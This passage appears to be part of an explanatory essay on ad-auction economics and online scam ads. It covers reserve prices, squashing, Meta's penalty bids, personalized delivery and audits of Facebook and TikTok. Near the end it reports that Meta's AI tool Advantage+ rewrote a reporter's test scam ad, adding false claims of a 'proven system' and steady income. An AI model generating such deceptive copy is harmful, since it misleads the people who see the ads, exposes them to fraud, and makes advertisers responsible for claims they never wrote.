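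Suppose an honest shop, C, joins the auction with flashing ads that drive people off the site. Its score is $24.00, so it beats F in an ordinary auction. But its ads cost the platform $8 in future revenue, and once the platform deducts the hidden costs, F wins by $18.60 to $16.00. The platform then shows a fraudulent ad instead of an annoying but honest one, and by its own measure this makes viewers better off.

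### Google's long-term experiments

Platforms can estimate hidden costs by experiment, and Google's search-ads team did so more than a decade ago. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how ads change people's later willingness to click. They called a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

An ordinary experiment compares clicks from a group that sees the usual ads with clicks from a group that sees a changed selection. The difference combines an immediate effect (the ads on the page are different) with a learned one (people have come to trust the ads more or less). The learned effect is small, so the immediate one easily hides it. The researchers therefore ran the changed ads for typically about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what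 people had learned.

This method gives no results until the experiment ends. To follow the change as it happened, the team also showed the changed ads to a newly picked group of people each day, for that day only. That day's group and the long-term group saw the same kind of ads, but only the long-term group had months of experience with them.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the average quality of the ads they had seen. The paper measured quality by the relevance of the ads and the quality of their landing pages. In 2011 Google changed its ranking formula to include an ad's long-term effect, with more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two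 years. Stourm and Bax report that the cut substantially reduced revenue at first but raised click rates by up to 4% within ten weeks.

This is good evidence that a platform can have a financial reason to remove bad ads, and that Google acted on it. The incentive probably applies to some fraud as well, because people who merely sense that an ad is dishonest may click less afterwards, and they far outnumber the victims. But Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning across whole groups, and a group's average changes little when a few people suffer large losses. Suppose a thousand people each see F's ad once. Even if its victims never clicked on another ad, the group's click rate would fall by only about 0.04%.

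### How much do ads cost Facebook?

Facebook users seem to react little to the number of ads they see. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid ads for one group, cutting the number they saw by 82%. These users spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks, and the effect on their overall engagement stayed small over 19 weeks.

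For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for someone else. Over the longer run, those users spent 13% less time on the platform. So Facebook has more to lose from showing ads that don't suit the user than from showing many ads. That gives it a reason to match ads to people's interests, but scam ads can match those interests too.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger experiment that Facebook has run since 2013, in which a random 0.5% of users see almost no ads. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,166 people in 13 countries various sums to give up Facebook for a month. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, perhaps because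 some of the ads led them elsewhere.

Several of the researchers worked for Meta, and neither study separated fraudulent ads from the rest. The group with ads saw whatever scams Facebook was showing at the time, but the median value users place on access would hardly change if a few of them lost a great deal of money. Victims also may not count the loss against Facebook when deciding what access is worth. The results suggest that most users put up with advertising and that showing it does the platform little harm, but they leave open how much harm fraudulent ads do.

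Other evidence conflicts with Google's experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahni and Zhang on a search engine, in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied than people who saw 17% fewer. Search ads can be useful, and an estimate of hidden cost from one platform or kind of ad may not hold for another.

### "Low severity"

Meta's internal documents suggest that its managers judged scams partly by what they cost the company. According to Horwitz, a 2022 document classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and treated them as a bad "user experience". It also noted a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection.

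Meta told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. According to a 2022 document, these scams threatened engagement and revenue because they might upset advertisers and public figures. Someone who pays $60 for goods that never arrive loses the same amount whether the shop impersonates a famous brand or uses an invented name, but the famous brand may be a large advertiser and can complain to Meta directly.

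Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents give a selective view of the company's approach. He also said that Meta had substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads in recent years. The 2022 classification put fraud in the same category as irritating ads, as a quality score does, but it predates some of Meta's stronger measures, including the penalty bids that make it more expensive for suspected fraudsters to win an auction.

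### If the auction counted the users' loss

A platform could in principle charge for the whole user cost, meaning the harm or annoyance an ad causes the viewer. For F this would be at least $24 per thousand views. F's adjusted bid of −$2.40 would then equal the sum of *v* and *e* that Parker and colleagues use in *Audited Auctions*.

Even a correct charge can fail when software does the bidding. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studies automated bidders that try to win as much value as possible while spending no more in total than that value. Such a bidder will take a loss in one auction if gains elsewhere cover it. Its best strategy is to bid the value of each ad placement multiplied by the same number, which is at least one.

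An example adapted from their proof has one advertiser, two auctions and no competitors. The advertiser pays the user cost of each ad it shows:

| | First auction | Second auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the advertiser | $0.10 | $11.00 |
| User cost | $0.90 | $10.00 |
| Value minus user cost | −$0.80 | $1.00 |

An advertiser that considered each auction separately would skip the first and win the second, for a net benefit of $1.00. The automated bidder multiplies both bids by nine, so it bids $0.90 in the first auction and wins that too. It pays $10.90 in total for placements worth $11.10, which is within its limit. The net benefit falls to $0.20 because the bidder has used its gain in the second auction to pay for an ad that did more harm than good. With other numbers, nearly all of the benefit can disappear.

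Multiplying every user cost by the same factor doesn't solve the problem, because bidders inflate their bids by different amounts. Deng and colleagues prove that suitable factors guarantee at least half of the best possible net benefit when set for each auction, and at least a quarter when set for each bidder. In simulations with partly artificial data from a major search engine, these two methods closed 14% and 9% of the gap between the starting point and the best outcome. Two variants based on how competitive the auctions were closed 29% and 20%, though they had no such guarantee.

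A platform may not have the information about advertisers' values that it would need to calculate the guaranteed factors. The proofs also assume that the platform already knows the user cost of every ad. It can estimate that cost for an irritating ad through surveys and experiments. But a platform that knew F's user cost was $24 would know that F was a fraudster, and could ban it without any new pricing rule.

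Even a platform that knows exactly how unpleasant its ads are may show more of them than would be best for society. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) models a platform that sells access to content and also shows ads. Each ad brings in some revenue and causes some nuisance, and people differ in how much they value the content and dislike the ads. Ads on a cheap plan earn money directly, and they also make that plan less attractive, which lets the platform charge more for a better one.

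Ichihashi and colleagues also find that more profitable advertising can weaken a platform's incentive to improve its content. When ads earn more, the platform opens more content to people who pay little or nothing, so it can show them ads. Improving that content then gives other people less reason to pay for the expensive plan.

In this model, the platform and its users have the same information about how unpleasant the ads are. Users can take the nuisance into account when they choose a plan, or pay to avoid it. People who are about to lose $60 through F's ad can't do either with that loss, because F makes money only from people who don't expect it.

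## Can higher prices screen out fraud?

Charging advertisers for the harm their ads do to users works only if the platform knows how much harm each ad does. Raising the reserve price doesn't require that knowledge, and platforms already have a reason to do it, since a well-chosen reserve earns them more. A higher reserve also removes some worthless ads. But F can pay up to $1.08 for a click and shop A only $0.60, so raising the reserve drives out the honest shop before F.

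### How a platform chooses a reserve price

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out how a seller should set a reserve price when it knows the distribution of bidders' values but not what the item is worth to each bidder. Ostrovsky and Schwarz adapted his rule to search ads in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (2009).

The logic is easiest to follow with a single advertiser, who either pays the reserve or leaves. If the platform raises the reserve by a cent, it earns one cent more whenever the advertiser still buys, but it loses the whole reserve whenever that extra cent drives the advertiser away. The best reserve is the point where the gain and the loss balance. In Myerson's formula, it is the value *v* at which:

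v − (1 − G(v)) / g(v) = 0

Here *v* is the value of a click to an advertiser, G(v) is the share of advertisers for whom a click is worth *v* or less, and g(v) measures how densely advertisers cluster around *v*. Economists call the left-hand side the "virtual value". The rule assumes that all bidders' values are drawn from the same distribution and that the virtual value rises with *v*.

Suppose click values are spread evenly from zero to $1.40. A click worth v then has a virtual value of 2v − $1.40, which is zero at $0.70. Half of all advertisers would pay a reserve price of $0.70, so the platform expects $0.35 from each click it offers to a single advertiser. With a reserve of $0.60 or $0.80, it would expect about $0.34.

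The best reserve price is the same however many advertisers compete, but its benefit shrinks as their number grows, because the runner-up's bid is then usually above the reserve. In an example by Ostrovsky and Schwarz with one ad position, the best reserve raises expected revenue by 25% with two bidders and by less than a third of 1% with six. The reserve matters more on a page with several positions, because advertisers can otherwise get the lower positions very cheaply. The gain with six bidders is then 45%.

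Ostrovsky and Schwarz also cite Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's result that when similar bidders compete for a single item, one extra bidder raises the seller's expected revenue more than the best possible reserve price does. In the two-bidder example, the reserve raises expected revenue from 0.33 to 0.42, while a third bidder would raise it to 0.50 without a reserve. A platform that bans an advertiser therefore can't count on a higher reserve to make up for the lost competition.

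### Yahoo's experiment

Yahoo tested the rule on its search ads in 2008. Until then, its minimum had been 10 cents a click for every keyword, a figure it had reached by trial and error after starting at 1 cent in 1998. For 461,648 keywords, Yahoo estimated what clicks were worth to advertisers from the number of bidders and the average and spread of their bids. It left out the highest bid because, under second-price rules, any larger bid would have had the same result. The estimated best minimum was above 10 cents for almost 90% of the keywords. The median estimate was 20 cents, and a tenth of the estimates were 72 cents or more.

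Yahoo set most of the new reserves about halfway between 10 cents and the estimated best level. Simulations suggested that this would capture most of the gain, and that setting a reserve too high could cost considerably more than setting it too low by the same amount. The company applied the new reserves to a random 95% of the keywords and kept the old reserve for the rest.

The new reserves removed almost one ad per page on average. In their 2009 draft, Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated that revenue rose by 2.7%, after adjusting for changes in how often people searched for each keyword. They also found a much larger gain, about 10%, on keywords with few advertisers, as the theory predicts. The version they published in 2023 replaced the 2.7% estimate but still reports a substantial increase. Yahoo's president, Sue Decker, told investors that the new reserves were probably the most significant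 of several upgrades behind an 11% rise in revenue per search.

Reserve prices can also raise revenue outside search. In a field experiment at a major publisher that sells space through ad exchanges, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found a 35% gain. That gain is relative to having no reserve, whereas Yahoo already had one.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz counted the ads that disappeared, but they did not examine whether honest or fraudulent advertisers had placed them.

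### Which advertisers drop out

Suppose the platform sets the $0.70 reserve from the example above. The two honest shops, A and B, drop out because a click is worth only $0.60 to A and $0.48 to B. F stays and pays $0.70 for each of its 20 clicks, which raises the platform's revenue from $12.00 to $14.00 per thousand views. F's victims still lose $24. A reserve above $1.08 would exclude F as well, but then nobody would buy the spot.

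The reserve price tests how much an advertiser can pay, which has no fixed connection with honesty. An honest shop with a large margin would also pass. But a fraudulent seller that ships nothing has a large margin by design, and the more it takes from each victim, the higher the reserve price it can afford.

When F is absent, a $0.70 reserve leaves the spot empty and costs the platform the $9.60 that A would have paid. In this example, the higher reserve would raise revenue only if F took part in more than about 83% of the auctions. A company that wants revenue will therefore keep the reserve low enough for A in markets where fraud is rare. But in markets where fraudsters are concentrated, such as technical support on Bing, their high bids push up the reserve that the rule recommends if the platform estimates click values from bids, as Yahoo did.

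A reserve works better against ads that are worth little to the people who place them. Some websites have almost no content of their own and earn a few cents by showing each visitor more ads. If such a site can afford only $0.10 a click, a reserve of $0.20 removes it and leaves A and B in the auction.

Some fraudsters may also bid too little to meet a higher minimum bid. If nobody on Bing had changed their bids, a minimum just above the default bid would have removed, among advertisers who used the more precise kinds of keyword match, about five in six of the fraudulent ones and two in three of the honest ones. The fraudsters who spent the most would have stayed.

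According to Athey, higher reserves at first benefit search engine users, because ordinary search results replace worse ads. Eventually they harm users, because they start to remove ads that are more useful than the results that replace them. Athey also notes that advertisers' interests conflict with the platform's medium-term revenue. The benefit to users depends on the reserve removing the worst ads first, but it would remove F's ad last, even though that ad is the most harmful of the three.

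Many platforms also lower the minimum price per click, or reserve, for ads that people click often. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Revenue Optimization in the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, compared this practice with a flat reserve, the same for every advertiser. In an example with two advertisers, where one's ad drew twice as many clicks as the other's, the adjusted reserve raised expected revenue by 34% and the flat one by 52%. Yet Google had switched from a flat reserve to an adjusted one in 2005, and Yahoo used adjusted reserves in its experiment.

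The difference matters when F advertises its false discount and draws clicks from 3% of viewers. A flat reserve of $0.70 per click would cost F $21.00 for 30 clicks. An adjusted reserve that charged $0.70 per click to a shop with a 2% click rate would charge F only about $0.47 per click, or $14.00 in total. The adjustment lowers F's price per click because its false claim attracts more clicks, as the ranking score does.

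### Squashing

Another way to raise prices is to make the predicted response rate count for less. This is called squashing. Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock of Yahoo introduced it in 2007, and the ranking score becomes:

ranking score = bid × (predicted response rate)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the formula is the ordinary ranking score. At 0, the response rate has no effect and the platform ranks ads by bid alone, as the earliest search auctions did. Values in between reduce the advantage of an advertiser whose ads draw many clicks, so that advertiser must pay more to stay ahead.

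Yahoo's chief economist, Preston McAfee, confirmed that the company had used squashing since 2007, according to The Register's *Yahoo! 'handicaps' its search ad auctions* (2010). He compared it to a golf handicap. An advertiser with a very high click rate is hard to beat, so its rivals have little reason to bid more. Squashing gives them a better chance of winning, so everyone bids higher. Yahoo acknowledged that the extra revenue came "at the expense of advertiser and user satisfaction", and recommended first setting a limit on how much relevance to give up.

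For F, squashing has two opposite effects. It reduces the discount F gets for lying. The table shows what happens per thousand views when F runs the ad with the false discount, with a 3% click rate, against shop A at 2%:

| Exponent γ | F's price per click | Platform's revenue | F's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no squashing) | $0.40 | $12.00 | $20.40 |
| 0.5 | $0.49 | $14.70 | $17.70 |
| 0 (bid alone) | $0.60 | $18.00 | $14.40 |

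F wins in every row. Even in the last row, it earns more than the $9.60 it made with its original ad, because the lie still brings in ten extra clicks.

Squashing also gives more weight to the bid, where F is strongest. Suppose shop A improved its ad until 4% of viewers clicked on it. Its ordinary score would be $24.00, which beats the $21.60 of F's original ad, but with an exponent of 0.5, F would win again. The extreme case is ranking by bid alone, the rule Yahoo used when Animesh and colleagues found signs of adverse selection there.

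Squashing can improve the choice of ads as well as raise revenue. In *Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*, Lahaie and McAfee point out that clicks are rare and new ads keep arriving, so many predicted click rates are little better than guesses. An ad that has done unusually well in a short time has probably been lucky, and an exponent below 1 corrects for that. Using Yahoo's records for 200 keywords in June 2010, they found that ranking with exponents well below 1 could show people more valuable ads, even on keywords with many searches.

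In their model, a platform with no click data can do no better than rank by bid alone. This helps a fraudster who returns under a new name, because the new account has no record that the platform could use against it.

Squashing may have changed or disappeared since then. Google's published explanations in 2010 did not mention it, and the company did not answer The Register's questions about it. Thompson and Leyton-Brown wrote in 2013 that search engines kept too many details secret for outsiders to be certain of current practice.

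### Penalty bids

Reserves and squashing apply to honest and fraudulent advertisers alike. In 2024 Meta began charging higher prices specifically to advertisers it suspected of fraud. Before an auction, its software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster. If the estimate is high but below the ban threshold, the advertiser has to pay a surcharge, called a penalty bid, to win. Horwitz described the system in a Reuters story republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In its documents, Meta called penalty bids a centrepiece of its efforts to reduce scams.

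Meta has not published the formula, so the arithmetic here is only an illustration. Suppose the platform multiplies F's ranking score by a penalty factor below 1, then charges F the least it could have offered and still won. To match A's $12.00 after the penalty, F has to pay $12.00 divided by the factor. The figures are per thousand views:

| Penalty factor | F's score after the penalty | Winner | Winner pays | F's profit | Victims' losses |
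|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | $21.60 | F | $12.00 | $9.60 | $24.00 |
| 0.7 | $15.12 | F | $17.14 | $4.46 | $24.00 |
| 0.6 | $12.96 | F | $20.00 | $1.60 | $24.00 |
| 0.5 | $10.80 | A | $10.80 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.4 | $8.64 | A | $9.60 | $0 | $0 |

The penalty raises the platform's revenue until it is strong enough to remove F's ad. At a factor of 0.7, the ad still appears and the same people lose the same money, but the platform's share of the $24 rises from $12.00 to $17.14. Revenue peaks at a factor of about 0.56, just before F loses, when the platform collects nearly $21.60 and F keeps almost nothing. If the penalty is slightly harsher, A, the honest shop, wins and revenue drops to about $12.00. At a factor of 0.5, A still wins and the platform earns less than it did with no penalty.

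A mild penalty can still protect people if F has a limited budget. With $1,000 to spend, F can buy about 83,000 views at $12.00 per thousand, but only about 58,000 at $17.14. Its victims then lose $1,400 instead of $2,000, and its profit falls from $800 to $260. The platform collects the same $1,000 from F and can sell the other 25,000 views to A for $240. The protection disappears if F can reinvest its takings fast enough to keep buying views.

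### Which frauds a penalty removes

Fraudsters differ in how much they can pay, so a single factor will remove some and only raise the price for others. Without a penalty, a weaker fraudster with a score of $15.00 would beat A and pay $12.00. A factor of 0.7 cuts its score to $10.50, so A wins and pays that amount. The platform loses $1.50 on this auction but collects an extra $5.14 from F. If each fraudster competes for the same number of views, total revenue falls only when there are more than about 3.4 weaker fraudsters for each one like F.

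The fraudsters who remain are those who take the most from their victims. A factor of 0.5 keeps F out at its present price of $60. If F could charge $67 without losing buyers, its score would rise to $24.40, or $12.20 after the penalty, and it would win again. Investment scams are even harder to price out. On the rough estimate from Qurium's records, a marketer who recruits victims for one could pay $3.50 a click. At a 2% click rate, that is a score of $70 per thousand views, and only a factor below about 0.17 would let A win.

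Penalties also have less effect where fraudsters mostly compete with each other, as they did on Bing. If F faces an identical fraudster and both have a factor of 0.7, the penalties cancel out and the winner pays $21.60, the same as without them. The penalties change the result only if they bring both fraudsters below an honest rival.

A smaller surcharge is enough to make an honest shop lose an auction than a fraudulent one. Suppose Meta's software wrongly suspects A in an auction against B alone. A loses if its factor is below 0.8, because its score then falls under B's $9.60. F can still beat A with a factor as low as 0.56. A's margin is thinner, so it has less room to absorb a surcharge, whatever the reason for it.

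### Deterrent or premium?

The reported financial effect of penalty bids is consistent with a mixture of fraudsters. According to Horwitz, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but make more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue. Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that penalty bids were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the launch showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue.

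Meta says penalty bids deter fraud by cutting into a suspected fraudster's profits and reducing the number of people who see its ads, even when Meta isn't certain enough to ban it. The fall in revenue supports this, since a surcharge designed only to make money should have raised revenue. Some of the fall may have come from honest advertisers that Meta penalized by mistake.

Reuters also described the surcharge as a premium that Meta charges for ads from suspected rogue marketers. That description fits whenever the advertiser still wins the auction, because Meta then shows an ad from a customer it estimates is probably cheating people, and collects more for it. A slight fall in total revenue is consistent with this, since the total combines losses from ads that disappeared with gains from ads that stayed.

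Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta penalized one large advertiser with higher prices instead of removing it. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on an internal list of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

The reported fall in scam reports may also reflect users who stopped reporting because they got no response. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned the value of such a fall as evidence, since Meta's own staff had found that the company was failing to act on most valid reports. If Meta compared similar groups of users over the same period, discouragement should have affected both groups about equally, and the difference between them would be better evidence. Reuters's account gives neither the size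 of the fall nor the design of the tests.

Meta holds figures that could show which effect is larger. The most useful would be how many views suspected fraudsters received with and without the penalty, and how much they paid for them. It would also help to know what Meta does when a penalized advertiser keeps winning. A company that wanted the ad gone would increase the penalty until the advertiser lost, even though revenue would fall. In the example, a company that wanted the most revenue would stop at a factor of about 0.56, still showing F's ad.

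## Does ad delivery seek out the people most likely to be deceived?

The examples so far assumed that F's ad had the same click rate and sales rate for everyone who saw it. Real platforms predict each person's response separately, and some people are much easier to cheat than others. The advertiser first chooses who may see the ad (targeting), and the platform then decides which of those people do see it (delivery). A fraudster can target every adult in the country and let the platform find the ones who respond.

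### How delivery learns who responds

Platforms build profiles of their users' interests and record how people react to each ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through optimization* that platforms use these records to steer later ads towards people who are likely to respond and others like them.

Suppose F targets all American adults and asks the platform to optimize for sales. The platform first estimates each person's chance of buying from the ad's content and the person's past behaviour. F clears $54 on each sale, so its bid for a view is $54 times the estimated chance of a sale, and its ad appears where that bid is high enough to win the auction. When a few people buy, F's website reports the sales, and the platform raises its estimates for people who resemble the buyers. This immediately raises F's bids for views by those people, so more of the next views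 go to them, and their purchases strengthen the pattern. People with low estimates seldom see the ad, so the platform gets little new evidence about them.

The same steps help shop A find people who want its goods. But every sale F reports is a fraud, so people who resemble F's buyers resemble its victims.

F makes an average of 0.4 sales per thousand views. Suppose a tenth of the audience is much more susceptible than the rest, and the platform has learned to recognize them. Shop A's score is the same for everyone.

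| Per thousand views | Most susceptible tenth | Everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's sales | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| F's ranking score | $118.80 | $10.80 | $21.60 |
| Shop A's ranking score | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Winner | F | A | F |

Personalized delivery protects nine people in ten, because F now loses the auction for them and they see the honest shop's ad instead. But if F has $1,000 to spend, it still buys about 83,000 views at $12.00 per thousand, and all of those views go to the susceptible tenth. F finds about 183 victims instead of 33, and their total losses rise from $2,000 to $11,000.

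Penalty bids also work less well on this group. When the platform used average response rates, a penalty factor of 0.5 was enough to remove F's ad. Among the susceptible tenth, the same factor leaves F with a score of $59.40, so F still wins and pays $24.00 per thousand views. A would win only if the factor were below about 0.10. If a second, identical fraudster also bid and neither faced a penalty, the price of reaching these people would rise to $118.80 per thousand views, nearly ten times what A would pay.

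Meta's staff have described part of this loop in internal documents that Horwitz reported on. They wrote that people who click on a scam ad tend to get more scam ads, because Meta's system personalizes ads by interest. This description covers clicks, not losses, so someone who clicks out of curiosity and buys nothing may also get more scam ads, especially from advertisers who ask Meta for clicks instead of sales.

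A ban may not break the loop, because the record of what someone clicked is part of that person's profile, not the fraudster's account. The next fraudster with a similar ad could benefit from it. Fraudsters can also upload a list of past victims and ask Facebook for a "lookalike audience" of people who share their characteristics. But victims who become more careful will click less, and the platform's estimates for them should then fall. With F, that correction would come only after the promised delivery date.

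### Skew that no advertiser asked for

Experiments with honest ads show that delivery can pick out particular groups without instructions from the advertiser. Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 running hundreds of Facebook ads. With the same targeting, the audience could be over 80% male for bodybuilding ads and over 90% female for cosmetics ads. Among job ads, the most skewed audiences were 90% male for lumber work and 75% Black for taxi companies.

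The researchers also made some pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could read the image. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture, so Facebook's software must have predicted who would respond partly from the ad itself, not only from viewers' reactions. If a fraudster's replacement account runs an ad that resembles earlier ones, the platform can therefore make a reasonable guess about the audience before the first sale.

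Prices can skew delivery too. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) tested an ad for careers in science and technology that they meant to be gender-neutral. It ran in 191 countries and reached 20% more men than women, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute. Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to advertisers' competition for young women, which raises the price of reaching them. The same effect would make the people honest advertisers value least the cheapest for a fraudster to reach. If the honest shops' scores were half as high for retired people, F would pay $6.00 per thousand views instead of $12.00.

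Researchers have since found persistent skew in ads for education, employment and housing, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026). None of these experiments involved fraudulent ads.

### What 132 Facebook users saw

In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) studied the ads that real users received. They enrolled 184 people in the United States, of whom 132 counted as active because they contributed at least 30 ads over three months. Between November 2021 and September 2022, a browser extension collected the participants' ads and Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser had chosen its audience.

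The researchers and two hired students sorted a random sample of 32,587 ads by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the page it led to, looked at the advertiser's Facebook page and read reviews. They then grouped the kinds of ad that participants disliked most under the heading "problematic":

| Category | Examples | Share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Guaranteed monthly income, fraudulent offers | 1.8% |
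| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, "click to find out" | 3.9% |
| Potentially prohibited | Tobacco, unsafe supplements | 0.8% |
| Sensitive | Loans, credit cards, gambling, weight loss | 6.9% |

The "problematic" label therefore covers much more than fraud. About half of the ads in these categories concerned sensitive subjects, and many of those may have been honest. Even the deceptive category includes misleading claims that fall short of fraud.

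For the median participant, 10% of ads were problematic, but some people saw them more than three times as often. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated: 36 people received 80% of all views of them, compared with 60 people for the same share of neutral ads. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because there were only 542 deceptive ads among 132 people, or about four each.

Participants in the monthly surveys reported disliking 49% of the deceptive ads, compared with 29% of the neutral ones. They did not report disliking the other half of the deceptive ads even when researchers asked directly, which suggests that a quality score based on user feedback could miss many deceptive ads.

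### Advertiser or platform?

Advertisers had given no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic ads. They had kept Facebook's default audience of all American adults, about 267 million people, so any difference in who saw these ads arose after targeting. Ali and colleagues compared groups of participants by the share of problematic ads among all the ads they saw, then repeated the comparison using only untargeted ads. The differences below are in percentage points:

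| Group | All ads | Untargeted ads only |
|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980 | 5.1 more problematic | 7.7 more problematic |
| Women | 6.4 fewer problematic | 5.9 fewer problematic |
| Black participants | 1.3 more clickbait | No clear difference |
| Hispanic participants | No clear difference in deceptive ads | 2.8 more deceptive |

The gap for women came largely from financial ads, which include ordinary savings accounts as well as expensive loans. The extra clickbait that Black participants saw appears to have come from advertisers' targeting, since there was no clear difference among untargeted ads.

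Older people saw more problematic ads partly because advertisers of deceptive ads and clickbait included older age groups more often than other advertisers did. Facebook also showed older people more of the problematic ads that were untargeted, but the excess was mostly clickbait. Deceptive ads' share of all the ads people saw was 1.1 percentage points higher for older people, but among untargeted ads alone the difference could have been due to chance.

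The result for Hispanic participants is the most direct evidence that delivery itself steers deceptive ads towards a particular group. Deceptive ads made up 1.4% of untargeted ads in the comparison group of younger white men without a degree, so the extra 2.8 points estimated for Hispanic participants would triple the share. But only 16 active participants were Hispanic, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5 points.

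Ali and colleagues also could not determine why delivery was uneven. Some groups may click more on such ads or be cheaper to reach. The researchers did not know the advertisers' budgets or measure whether anyone lost money. They suggest only that targeting and delivery together "may create a feedback loop". Their data cover desktop computers but not the mobile app, and predate Meta's penalty bids.

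Meta's internal note attributes repeated scam ads to personalization. Together with the panel, it makes it likely that delivery concentrates scam ads on people who respond to them. Whether those people are also the easiest to cheat depends on how closely clicks and reported sales track actual losses. They track losses closely for a shop like F, where every reported sale is a loss for the buyer, but less closely for an investment scam, where the platform may see only a click or a sign-up.

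### The sellers behind targeted ads

Targeted ads may also lead people to worse sellers than they would find by searching. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) reports two experiments with nearly 500 participants each. Participants supplied ads they had seen on websites that commonly show targeted advertising. Research assistants then found competing products in ordinary search results, and the researchers compared these with the advertised products and with random ones.

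The ads were more likely to come from little-known, lower-quality vendors, and identical products cost more in the ads than in the search results. According to Li Jiang's *Discussion* of the study, prices in the second experiment were 25% higher on average in the ads, and vendors with a failing grade were significantly more common there. Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones, but mainly because they had already searched for those products.

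These results fit the idea that weak sellers have more need to buy attention. But the experiments compared ads with search results, not targeted ads with untargeted ones, so the difference may come from advertising in general. A low-quality or expensive vendor also isn't necessarily fraudulent. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues caution that their results come from display ads in the Chrome browser and may not extend to social media.

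Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, studied what happened after Apple limited apps' ability to track people. Fraud complaints fell significantly. Less precise ad delivery could have contributed, but so could fewer companies holding data for criminals to steal or buy. The second explanation fits better because the fall was concentrated in complaints about the misuse of personal information.

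### Two audits of TikTok

On TikTok, a user's behaviour can quickly affect the ads they see. For *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 56 automated accounts in March and April 2026 and recorded about 80,000 videos. In the part of the study that tested each kind of behaviour separately, 29.4% of the videos were ads. The figure rose to as much as 37.6% for accounts that liked or shared videos, but commenting had no such effect. If a constant proportion of ads is fraudulent, people who like and share more will see more fraudulent ads, even if the system doesn't target susceptible people.

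A platform can also turn off personalization for some users. European law forbids platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) compared automated TikTok accounts posing as minors and adults with the same interests. They found no sign of profiling in the formal ads, which advertisers pay TikTok to run, that were shown to minors. But the ban doesn't cover promotional videos outside the formal ad system, and these matched the minors' interests five to eight times more strongly than formal ads matched the adults'. The audit used only three pairs of accounts over ten days.

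Neither audit counted fraudulent ads, but the second suggests that a platform could show ads from suspected fraudsters without personalizing their delivery. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues propose a similar measure, an "optimization vacuum" for problematic ads that get past review. In the example, F would then compete on its average score of $21.60 and could no longer spend its whole budget on the susceptible tenth. A penalty factor of 0.5 would again be enough to keep it out.

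### When the platform also writes the ad

Ad delivery systems pick viewers who suit an ad, and newer tools also alter the ad for its viewers. In November 2025, Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tested Meta's defences by advertising a get-rich-quick scheme. He set up a flimsy website and bought ads that showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer. The ads asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year.

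Before the ads ran, a Meta feature called Advantage+ used AI to generate ten variants. Some showed AI-generated people of different ethnicities. The new text addressed people who were "tired of living paycheck to paycheck" and promised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". In his original ad, Horwitz had only asked a question about returns, and no system existed. Meta suggested he approve all the variants so its software could test them and spend his money on those that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters's rules against false statements.

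Such a test selects whatever wording gets the most responses. F had to invent the false discount that made its clicks cheaper. A tool that writes and compares variants could find an equally effective false claim without F's help, and different claims for different audiences. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company would be able to produce and test some 4,000 versions of an ad. An honest advertiser that approved the variants without reading them could also make claims it never wrote.

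Horwitz's own version started running within 20 minutes. It reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and after four days it had drawn well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. One inquiry came from a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

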